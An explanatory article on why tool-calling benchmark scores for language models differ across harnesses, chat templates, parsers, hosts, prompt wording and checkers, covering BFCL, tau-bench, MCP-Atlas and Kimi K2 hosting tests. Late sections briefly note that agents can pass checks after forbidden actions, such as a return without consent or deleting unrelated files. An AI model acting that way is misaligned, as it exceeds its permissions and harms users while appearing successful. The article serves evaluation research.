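# Why tool-calling scores for language models are hard to compare, and what reproduction and one-click evaluation can fix

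## How a tool-calling score is produced

Tool calling, or function calling, is how a language model uses outside software. The model itself produces only text, so to look up a flight, calculate a probability or change a database record, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives the values of its arguments. Other software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Assistants that search, book or write code for users depend on this exchange. A tool-calling benchmark is a set of tasks that tests how well a model handles it.

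A tool-calling score is usually reported as one percentage next to a model's name. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that a standard test was slow to arrive because it is hard to decide when a function call is valid and hard to collect functions as varied as those in real use. Their benchmark has since become the most common reference. One of its simplest questions shows most of what goes into a score.

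### One question from start to finish

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for the evaluation software Inspect, includes the following item in full. A user describes a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The question comes with a tool schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's name and parameters. The only tool is `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The ground truth, the answer the benchmark treats as correct, is the call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

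Evaluators first choose which items to run. The Inspect version covers only the group that contains the dice question, although the full benchmark has more than a dozen groups.

The harness, the software around the model, then turns the question and the schema into a prompt. With native tool calling, it passes the schema through the model's built-in interface for tools. With prompted tool calling, it describes the function in ordinary text and asks the model to reply with a call. The official software package for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* marks native calling by adding "-FC" to the model's name. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope has a yes-or-no setting for the same purpose, and another that replaces dots in function names with underscores, since some models don't accept dots. With either kind of calling, a rule called the chat template converts the list of messages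 and tools into the exact text the model reads.

The model then writes its reply. If its weights are open, the evaluator also has to choose serving software, the program that loads the model and generates its text. BFCL's package offers vLLM and SGLang. Other settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the maximum length of a reply.

The model returns only text, and a parser has to find the call in it. Suppose one model writes a JSON object with three named values, another writes `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)` without the names, and a third answers that the probability is about 0.13%. The third answer is right, but it fails a test of tool calling because it contains no call. Whether the call without names passes depends on the parser and on what the checker accepts. A fault in the template or the parser can therefore make a good reply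 fail.

Finally, a checker marks the call as pass or fail, either by running it and looking at the result or by reading it without running it. The dice question belongs to an executable group, and its entry specifies an exact match on the result. Most of BFCL's other single-turn items use syntax-tree matching, which compares the function name and arguments with a list of permitted values. The two methods can disagree even on the dice question. A model could count the rolls that are not sixes and write `k=15` and `p=0.4`. The probability is mathematically the same, so a checker that runs the call would pass it, provided it tolerates a rounding difference in the last decimal place, but a checker that compares arguments would fail it.

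The environment is whatever the tool acts on. For the dice question it is a few lines of arithmetic, but other tasks need a simulated file system, a database of airline bookings or a live website. The model makes a call, gets the result, and repeats this until the harness stops it. In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a turn ends when the model produces no valid call, and a model that takes more than 20 steps in one turn fails. That limit is also a choice, and because of it a model that needs 22 steps to reach the right result scores zero, just like a model that never reaches it.

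### What the score depends on

It helps to have a short notation for all this. Let B stand for a benchmark, meaning its tasks and its rule for averaging them. Let M be the model, H the harness (with its prompt, template, parser and serving settings), E the environment and C the checker. Running model M on task number i leaves a record rᵢ of everything the model wrote and everything the tools returned. The checker gives each record a 1 or a 0, and in the simplest case the score over N tasks is the mean:

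B(M, H, E, C) = [C(r₁) + C(r₂) + … + C(r_N)] / N

H and E do not appear on the right-hand side, but they shape every record.

Others divide the process slightly differently. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, builds an evaluation in Inspect from a dataset, a solver that produces answers and a scorer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as tasks, a harness and a success criterion. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score belongs to a whole configuration of model, harness and environment. It points out that benchmark packages usually bundle the tasks with their own system prompts, memory formats, tool schemas, retry policies and stopping rules. A given action format or retry policy may suit one model better than another.

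However, leaderboards generally show only M. BFCL is a partial exception because its "-FC" suffix records one feature of H. A difference between two models' scores can be attributed to the models only if H, E and C were the same for both. Even then, the result applies only to that H, E and C, and a different harness might favour the other model.

### BFCL and its versions

B changes too. BFCL grew out of Gorilla, a Berkeley project that trained open models to call functions. According to Salesforce's announcement of a later joint benchmark, the project then needed a way to measure whether models were good at it. The leaderboard was online by March 2024, when Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that Gorilla's model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten.

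Version 1 tested single-turn requests that called for one call, a choice among several functions, or several calls at once. Version 2 added "live" items, with functions and questions contributed by users and companies. Version 3 added multi-turn tasks, and version 4 added web search and memory under the heading "agentic". G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's README, dates these three updates to August 2024, September 2024 and July 2025. The older material stayed in the benchmark. *STAR* (2026), a paper on very small function-calling models, explains that the "Non-Live" score in version 3 comes mainly from the version 1 data and the "Live" score from version 2.

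The criterion for success varies within the benchmark. Single-turn items mostly use syntax-tree matching. In multi-turn tasks that change something, the checker compares the file system or user data with the expected state after each turn. In tasks that only read information, it looks for the necessary calls in the record and allows extra ones. In irrelevance items, none of the tools fits the question, and the correct response is to make no call.

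The overall score combines these groups, and the weights have changed a great deal. For version 3, the table shows the plain mean of 17 subsets used in EvalScope's sample output. For version 4, it shows the official weights, as listed in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. The last column comes from *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), a paper on automated post-training that left out web search and rescaled the remaining weights.

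| Group | v3, plain mean of subsets | v4, official weights | v4 without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Live, single-turn | 35.3% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Live, single-turn | 23.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Relevance and irrelevance | 17.6% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Multi-turn | 23.5% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Memory | none | 20% | 25% |
| Web search | none | 20% | none |

A model that gets every single-turn and irrelevance item right and fails everything else would score 76.5% under the version 3 column and 30% under version 4. Such a profile is plausible, since *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which uses BFCL to test a training method, notes that a model can be close to the ceiling on Non-Live items while failing the multi-turn ones. Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared directly, and a drop between versions is not evidence that a model got worse. Even two version 3 scores should be compared with care,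 because *STAR* describes the overall score as a weighted average, whereas the one in EvalScope's sample is a plain mean.

In EvalScope's sample run of version 4, the model qwen-plus answers ten items from each of 22 subsets and gets an overall score of 52.1%. A plain mean of the same 22 subset scores would be 63.6%, so the weighting alone lowers the score by 11.5 percentage points.

Weights also determine how much a single item matters. The full version 4 has 5,106 items by EvalScope's count, including 400 simple Python calls much like the dice question and 200 web-search questions. Under the official formula, one web-search question is worth 0.1 points of the overall score, 48 times as much as one simple Python call. The Python call is worth only about 0.002 points because all 400 together make up a twelfth of a group with a weight of 10%.

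A BFCL score also depends on an outside service. BFCL runs its web searches through SerpAPI, a paid interface to search engines, and EvalScope warns that an evaluator without enough credit may get zeros throughout. Gorilla's package counts any category that nobody ran as zero in the overall score. The maximum without web search is therefore 80%, and a reader can't tell from the overall score whether the model searched badly or never searched.

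Researchers deal with this in different ways. *ImproveAnyTask* rescales the total and warns that the result is not comparable with the official score. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of fine-tuned small models, reports scores for the groups it ran and gives no overall score. Leaving out the overall score is safer, because readers can easily mistake a rescaled total for the official one when it is quoted outside the paper.

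### The other benchmarks

ToolBench, which *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced, is much larger. *ToolGate* (2026) reports that it contains 16,464 web interfaces from the marketplace RapidAPI, in 49 categories, and more than 126,000 instruction-solution pairs. Its evaluator is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model succeeded. The pass rate is the share of instructions that the judge marks as complete, and the win rate is how often it prefers one solution to another. Because the tools belong to outside companies, whoever runs the benchmark has little control over E. When *StableToolBench* (2024) retested the interfaces, only 44.4% still worked.

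*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses a small database under the evaluator's control as its environment, and the difficulty lies in the conversation. The model plays a customer-service agent with a written policy to follow, and a second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent succeeds if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain required strings, such as the amount of a refund.

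*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Success in this domain depends only on conditions in the final state, such as the phone having service. The benchmark as a whole also allows checks on the agent's actions and on what it told the customer, and each task specifies which checks it uses.

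The remaining two benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model discover and call tools provided by separate programs, called servers. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or finding news, and offers 527 tools across 70 servers. An LLM judge reads the record of each attempt and a list of key points, then marks the attempt as a success or failure. The model has to find the right tool before it can use it, and the paper attributes nearly half of the failures to that search.

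*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. Each task has a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain. A judge scores each claim as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the task passes if the mean is at least 0.75. An answer can therefore miss one claim out of four and still pass, but not one out of three. The judge looks only at the final answer, so how the model found the facts does not affect the score. The best of the 20 models in the study, Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks.

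These percentages measure different things. A score of 80% on BFCL combines the weighted results of several kinds of check. On τ-bench, it would mean that 80% of tasks ended with the correct database and the right strings in the replies, and on MCP-Atlas, that 80% of final answers contained enough of the expected facts.

### Three different questions about a score

People may doubt a benchmark score because of any of three problems, and fixing one will not necessarily help with the others.

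Running the same test twice can give different scores even when M, H, E and C all stay fixed, because models, LLM judges and simulated users all produce their output partly by chance. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with one unchanged setup and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. A single run from that series would be weak evidence of whether the model was better than another model ten points away.

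Two laboratories may each get consistent scores for the same model using different harnesses, yet their scores may still be far apart. More reruns will not close that gap. The laboratories would have to use the same H, E and C, or at least publish theirs so that readers could see where they differ. A careful reader can spot a small example of this problem in the BFCL totals with and without web search, but differences in a prompt or a parser are much harder to notice from outside.

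Agreement between runs or laboratories doesn't show that a score measures the ability it is named for, because a wrong entry in the ground truth produces the same wrong verdict every time and for everyone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task after issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent, which the policy forbids. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 task records from four benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 18.5% of the official verdicts.

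A score can also mislead when every item is graded correctly. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that some models that struggle with even simple calls, including Minerva-7B, get almost perfect scores on BFCL's hallucination group. This is probably because a model can pass most of the items without making a call. In one item, the user wants the area of a triangle and the only tool computes body mass index, so the correct response is no call, and a model that can hardly produce a valid call will pass. BFCL has 1,124 irrelevance items of this kind and 16 that test whether a model makes a call when it should.

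## How prompts, templates and parsers change the score

A model that makes no tool calls can get the same score as a model whose calls the serving software fails to extract. A benchmark normally stores what the software extracted rather than the raw text the model wrote, so the record contains no calls in either case. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to trace how the request is turned into the model's prompt and how the reply is parsed.

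### The way in and the way out

The chat template adds markers to the model's input that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A model learns a particular layout in training, so a template that omits a marker or puts the tool schemas in an unusual place gives it input unlike its training text.

When the model calls a tool, it usually writes the call between further markers, which the parser looks for. If the parser doesn't find them, it treats the reply as an ordinary message. The server then reports success and returns an empty list of calls.

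Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how much the template and parser can change a score. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, on parts of BFCL version 4. With the template and parser recommended in the guidance for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the model scored 0% on both simple Python calls and multi-turn tasks. With a template and parser made for the Coder model, it scored 96% on the Python calls and 19% on the multi-turn tasks. The weights, questions and checker were the same in both runs.

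They then exchanged the template and the parser separately and counted how many of 200 first requests produced a call that the software could read:

| | Recommended template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

Changing only one part does not improve the score. Under the recommended template, 166 of the 200 replies contained a call in JSON, but the parser could not read any of them. Wang and Sang found no fault in the parser, which correctly rejected text outside its format, because the template and the parser followed different conventions. An evaluator who replaced one part, saw no change and restored the original could easily conclude that the model can't call tools.

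Most of the lost replies were right. Wang and Sang ran a simple JSON extractor over the original 100 replies to the Python questions, without generating new ones, and 92 passed BFCL's official syntax-tree checker.

A mismatch of this kind can also hide differences between models. In a separate test with 100 programming problems, the server reported no calls for any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the raw replies contained unread calls in roughly 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 cases. These counts are approximate because they come from a pattern-matching classifier that is right about nine times in ten, but the difference between the models is large.

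A model can make calls that the parser reads correctly and still fail the task. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the dedicated template and parser raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance. The seven tasks solved without any call were presumably ones where the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

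Other software between the model and the harness can lose calls too. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a model developer's account of its own release, describes open-source parsers that could produce invalid calls when the server sent more than one token, or word fragment, at a time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of serving faults, describes a proxy that gives several parallel calls the same index number, so their arguments run together into one broken string. In that case, the model's output is correct and nothing raises an error.

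Some failures are visible. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a comparison of serving programs, llama.cpp returned an error for 34 of 85 pilot requests because it could not parse Llama-3.1-8B's calls. With the same model, vLLM and SGLang rejected any conversation history that had several calls in one turn. The programs also gave the model different text for the same request. In one case, SGLang's version was 364 tokens longer than the others'.

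In a long task, one lost call can waste more than one step. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 62% on the model's release card. The cause was a parsing failure that turned some replies into empty calls or calls to tools that did not exist. The harness reported these to the model as its own mistakes, and the model used further turns to correct calls that had been fine. After the parsing failure was fixed, the score was 64.64%.

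### Native and prompted calling

Prompted calling avoids some of these problems because the evaluator writes the instructions and chooses the reply format. But that format differs from the one the model was trained on. Evidence is mixed on whether prompted calling raises or lowers scores.

*Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) gives BFCL version 2 scores for two OpenAI models in both modes:

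| Model | Native | Prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.79% | 78.52% | +3.73 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.72% | 80.25% | +5.53 points |

Both models score higher in prompted mode than in native mode, and the choice of mode also affects their ranking. They are nearly level in native mode, but the smaller model leads by 1.73 points in prompted mode. The advantage of prompting also varies with the template. When the researchers added one that guides the model's reasoning, GPT-4o scored only about half a point higher in prompted mode (80.83%) than in native mode (80.26%).

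*MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of tools offered through MCP, found a large effect in the opposite direction. With a small set of tools, Claude-4-Sonnet scored 62.28% with native calling and 35.55% with prompted calling. In the standard setting, which has more tools, its score fell from 62.36% to 15.10%. When prompted, the model often invented the tools' responses instead of waiting for them, and the researchers blame a mismatch between their prompt and the format used in its training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, scored slightly higher with prompted calling in both settings.

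Model size may be part of the explanation. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) argues that rigid native formats cause formatting errors in small models, which handle ordinary instructions better. Size doesn't explain GPT-4o, though, and it would be unwise to predict the better mode for a new model without testing both. BFCL's "-FC" suffix, which marks native scores, therefore matters when comparing models, because one model's native score and another's prompted score differ in mode as well as model.

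Prompted mode also requires a choice of notation for the schemas and calls. BFCL version 4 introduced a test of format sensitivity, which the Gorilla project's README lists among the additions of July 2025. The official weights add up to 100% without this test, so a model could be very sensitive to format without lowering its overall score. EvalScope mentions format sensitivity in its description of version 4, but none of the 22 subsets it runs is specifically for testing it.

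In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested models on BFCL's own questions after replacing JSON with two more compact notations, including TOON, which drops most quotation marks and brackets and uses indentation and table-like rows. When only the tool schemas and results were in TOON and the model could still write its calls in JSON, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on the Non-Live items, the largest drop in the study. The same model gained 13 points from TOON on a different benchmark, so a format that suits a model on one test may not suit it on another. Kutschka and Geiger used prompted mode throughout because this check can't be run through native interfaces, which convert the schemas to text themselves and return calls only as JSON.

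Part of such a change in score may come from how the checker treats format and have little to do with choosing a tool. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) gave models instructions that revealed different amounts of the output format BFCL requires. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains mainly tracked how much of the format the instructions revealed. Some instructions seemed to lower scores by three points or more, but the loss shrank to less than three points once the scoring ignored differences of format. Similarly, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that in 140,000 replies from four models to ordinary questions, whether software could extract the answer explained much of the difference in accuracy between output formats.

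### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is the most detailed public account of how such faults arise and how hard they are to find. It describes an engineer's attempt to make Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, work as well on vLLM as on Moonshot AI's own service. The test used 4,000 requests, some of which called for a tool. Moonshot AI's service produced 1,286 replies with tool calls, all valid. The first run on vLLM produced 248, of which 218 were valid.

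The main fault was a missing start-of-turn marker. A prompt for Kimi K2 should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which the chat template adds when the serving software sets an option. vLLM set the option but dropped it, without a warning, before it reached the template. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only options that a model's template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. Without the marker, the prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text.

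The engineer found this by applying the template by hand and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot AI's team then changed the model's files to include the option explicitly in the function's definition.

A smaller group of failures remained, all in conversations that already contained tool calls. The messages with those earlier calls had no other text, so their content was an empty string. vLLM converts such a string into a list with one empty text item to keep its internal format uniform. Kimi's template could only handle strings, so it printed the list literally into the prompt, with brackets and quotation marks. Moonshot AI rewrote the template to accept both strings and lists.

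The last fault was in how vLLM parsed the model's output. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser took the function's name from the part between the dot and the colon. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2`, a short form it had picked up from identifiers in the conversation history. Without a dot to split at, the parser failed and discarded the whole call, even if the rest was correct. Moonshot AI's service avoids this problem by renaming all earlier identifiers before the model reads them, and the recommended fix for everyone else is to do the same.

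None of these repairs touched the model's weights. The results before and after are as follows:

| | Moonshot AI's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The post's text gives 971 valid calls after the repair, but its results table and Moonshot AI's own results table both give 1,007, which is the number to use.

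Many of the remaining errors occurred when the model called a tool that appeared in the conversation history but was not offered in the current request. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer", which restricts the model's next words so that it can name only the tools in the request. At the time of the post, vLLM had no equivalent.

The developer's perfect record of 1,286 valid calls came from the model together with the renaming of identifiers and the Enforcer, but anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model. Restrictions of this kind can raise a score considerably. Wang and Sang tested a similar one on Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write instead of the testing tool in 22 of 100 programming problems. The restriction eliminated these wrong calls, and the number of solved problems rose from 44 to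 61.

### Two measures for checking a host

The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test for companies that host the model. Moonshot AI introduced it after users complained about unreliable tool calls. The test uses two measures.

Trigger F1 concerns the decision to make a call. For each request, the verifier compares the host's reply with the reply of Moonshot AI's own service. TP is the number of requests on which both made a call, FP the number on which only the host did, and FN the number on which only Moonshot AI's service did. Then:

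precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

trigger F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Schema accuracy concerns the form of the calls:

schema accuracy = replies with valid calls / replies with calls

For the repaired vLLM run, the post gives a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, so trigger F1 is 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524) = 83.57%. Schema accuracy is 1,007 / 1,325 = 76.0%.

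The percentages are enough to calculate the underlying counts. If 81.96% of 1,325 calls match, TP is 1,086 and FP is 239. A recall of 85.24% then implies 188 missed calls and 1,274 calls in the reference run, the same number as in Moonshot AI's table for its own service. The post gives a slightly different number, 1,286, because the service doesn't answer identically each time.

For that reason, an F1 of 100% is not a realistic target. When Moonshot AI compared repeated runs of its own service, the average F1 was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. It set the threshold for an acceptable host at 80%. The repaired vLLM version decides when to call a tool about as consistently as the original service, but it is weaker at formatting the calls.

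Schema accuracy can be misleading on its own. In the first, broken vLLM run it was 218 / 248 = 87.9%, higher than after the repair. The measure covers only the calls that get through, and very few did. The problem is visible in trigger F1, which could not have exceeded 33% even if all 248 calls had matched, because the reference was 1,274 calls.

Neither measure checks whether a call was appropriate. A call can satisfy the schema and still search for the wrong thing. Trigger F1 counts Moonshot AI's service as correct by definition, so a host loses points if it sensibly declines to search when that service searched. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation with 2,000 of the requests, includes a rambling conversation about images and poetry in which a search tool is available. The expected behaviour is no call, but only because Moonshot AI's service made none. Moonshot AI also sells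 access to that service in competition with the hosts it tests. However, the test data and code are public, so a host can check its own result.

### Differences between hosting companies

Moonshot AI's published comparison dates from 15 November 2025. The table shows some of its results for the September version of Kimi K2, including vLLM's.

| Host or software | Replies with calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger F1 |
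|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Schema accuracy for nominally the same model ranges from about 72% to 100%. Six entries, including vLLM and SGLang, score between 72% and 76%, while several others reach 100%. The most likely reason is that those at 100% restrict the output to valid calls, as Moonshot AI advises hosts to do. Groq's calls were also all valid, but its choices about when to make a call often differed from the reference.

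The results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, vary less, from 83.05% to 100%. Chutes scored lowest, and it made calls in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot AI's service. The hosts may have fixed some of these faults since, so the tables are better evidence of how much hosts can differ than of which one to choose today.

The settings of a request can distort a score as much as the software can. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong decoding settings. These include the temperature and top-p, which limits the model's choice of each next word to the most probable ones. In response, the company fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for the thinking mode on its own service. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running a later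 version, recommends a temperature of 0.6 when the thinking mode is off. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 for every model to treat them alike, but this tests a model like Kimi under conditions its developer advises against.

The company has since built a broader verifier. It first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

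Other open models have the same problem. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discusses a comparison of companies that host gpt-oss-120b. The median score on a mathematics exam was 93.3% at several hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at a company that sells compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, and it also reached 93.3% after an update. *Token Arena* (2026) still found that scores on a programming test varied by 5.7 points across 19 services that offered the model. These tests don't involve tools, but Willison considers tool calling especially vulnerable because a host has to reproduce the model's calling conventions exactly.

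### The wording of the question

Even with a suitable template and parser, the wording of a question can influence whether a model calls a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, studied this with six open models and tasks on molecules, graphs, written music, financial tables and mathematics, each worded five ways. In the multiple-choice tasks, all five wordings contain the same question and options and ask for a letter, but they differ in the order of the parts and in the final instruction, such as "Reply with a single letter" or "Respond with only the option letter". None of them mentions tools, which are described in a separate text that comes first and stays the same.

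To compare models a and b, let D(w) be the accuracy of a minus the accuracy of b under wording w. The wording spread is the largest D(w) minus the smallest. If a leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the spread is 17 points.

To find out what causes the spread, they ran the same questions under matched conditions, changing the procedure step by step. The table gives the average accuracy of one model, Phi-4, on the molecule questions.

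| Condition | What happens | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-token read | The most probable letter at the very start counts as the answer | 46% |
| Fixed readout | The letter comes after an added answer line | 52% |
| Reasoning | The model writes freely before the answer line | 57% |
| Supplied report | The prompt already contains the tool's result | 98% |
| Tools | The model may call tools by writing a line of text | 75% |
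| Constant tools | As above, but every tool answers "no information" | 51% |

The median spread between two models on the molecule questions was 2 points when the models were given the report and 17 points when they had to fetch the same information themselves. The tools return the same result under every wording, so the instability comes mostly from the models' decisions to call them.

The arithmetic is simple. A model's accuracy equals its accuracy without a call, plus the share of questions on which it makes a call times the difference a call makes:

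accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of questions with a call, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies with and without one. Phi-4 made a call on half of the molecule questions and was right about 98% of the time when it did, so an overall accuracy of 75% implies about 52% without a call. Its c varied by 27 points across the wordings. Given the 46-point difference between a₁ and a₀, that alone would move its overall accuracy by roughly 0.27 × 46, or 12 points.

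Shifts of this size can change a ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count a reversal when one model leads another by more than 5 points under one wording and trails it by more than 5 under another. With tools, 4 of the 15 model pairs reversed on the molecule questions, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. No pair reversed when the models reasoned without tools. The wordings that discouraged tool calls differed from model to model, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by avoiding one bad wording. An additional model, Qwen2.5-72B, called tools on at most 3% of the molecule questions under the wording that asked for the letter alone and on at least 61% under each of the others.

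Three of the models also ran with native calling, and on the molecule questions they called a tool every time under all five wordings. With the text-based tools, 10 of 12 comparisons between these models were more sensitive to wording than under the fixed readout, but with native calling none were. A rewritten description of the tools had the same effect for another three models, because it too made them call tools nearly every time.

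Some sensitivity to wording remained under the native interface. On graphs, one of nine comparisons was still affected, down from four. On the financial tables, where a tool returns only a row or a sum and the model must work out the rest, the number fell from six to four. Mistral-Small-24B, which was in all four affected table comparisons, called tools on 28% to 90% of the table questions depending on the wording, and Qwen3-8B did so on 24% to 84% of the mathematics problems. The models also still failed to stop when they should. When the tools returned no information, Qwen3-8B kept calling them until it ran out of calls or tokens on 44% of the table questions.

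## How answers are checked, and how often the checker is wrong

Even when the parser reads every call correctly, the checker can give the wrong verdict. A false failure is an attempt that did what the user asked but is marked as failed, and a false pass is the reverse. False failures lower a score and false passes raise it, so the total can look plausible even when there are a good number of both.

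### Checking a call

Syntax-tree matching compares a call with a list of permitted values. One BFCL item that EvalScope reproduces asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5 units. The ground truth permits only 10 for `base` and 5 for `height`, while `unit` may be "units" or omitted. A strict comparison fails a call that uses the singular "unit" because that value is not on the list, even though it means the same thing.

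The method doesn't need a working function behind the schema. Patil and colleagues present it as a way to cover thousands of functions, which would be hard if each one had to run. But someone has to list every acceptable value in advance. A false pass can happen when the list contains a wrong value, or when a call matches the list but would fail if run.

A checker that runs the call doesn't need the list of arguments, because any call that returns the right result passes, as with the dice question. A model can also pass after misreading the request. If it swaps the triangle's base and height, the area is still 25. Correct calls can fail because of rounding or because the tool's correct answer changes over time, as with a weather service.

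A weaker version of this check tests only whether the call runs, which is how EvalScope describes BFCL's executable items. Under that rule alone, a call that computes the probability of six sixes instead of five could still pass.

### Checking the final state

A state check compares only the final state of the database or file system with the expected one, so the agent can look things up in any order and make needless searches without failing. The check can reject a good outcome, however, because the ground truth usually contains one final state, while many requests have several good outcomes.

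In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand and found some with more than one acceptable answer. In one airline task, the customer could have three free bags or none, but only zero bags matched the ground truth. In another, two bookings qualified as the second-cheapest option. In a retail task, the agent had to give a reason for cancelling an order. Both "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake" were acceptable, but only the first matched the ground truth.

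Other ground-truth entries were wrong. One required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent can pass such a task only by making the same mistake as the ground truth. Cuadron and colleagues put the highest achievable score at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for retail.

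They list corrections to 24 airline and 18 retail tasks, but some of these corrections should not affect any verdict. One deletes a needless calculation from the reference solution, and another lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence. Neither correction changes the final database.

BFCL's multi-turn tasks have similar problems. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 of them, and the checker had marked 25 as failed, 20 because of a mismatch in state. In some of those 20, the agent had left out a required action, but in others the state differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. BFCL also compares states after each turn, so an agent can fail before it has a chance to correct its mistake in a later turn.

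False passes are most common where the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that does nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks it passed contain requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The retail figure is seven of 115 tasks, the same number that Qwen2.5-Coder passed in Wang and Sang's experiment when the serving software forwarded none of its tool calls.

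On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and one that made no mistakes would be expected to score about 70%, so much of the scale was unusable for comparing good models.

The later τ²-Bench has tasks of the same kind. In one example from EvalScope, a customer wants to cancel a trip and claims that a representative has approved the cancellation. The ground truth contains two lookups, no cancellation and no required text in the reply. It also contains a statement of what the agent should do, which a language model can check. An agent that does nothing could therefore pass or fail, depending on which of these parts the evaluator's software checks. The UK AI Security Institute's version for Inspect scores telecom tasks by the agent's calls, the information it gives and the final state, but scores most banking tasks by the database alone.

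State checks can also miss damage. Zhu and colleagues note that OSWorld, a test of computer use, checks only the parts of the system relevant to the task, so an agent could delete an unrelated file and still pass.

### Checking the reply

Some tasks ask for information, and the database can't show whether the agent gave it, so τ-bench searches the agent's messages for required strings. This is quick and repeatable, but a simple search for "50" rejects the correct answer "fifty dollars" and accepts "the refund is not $50".

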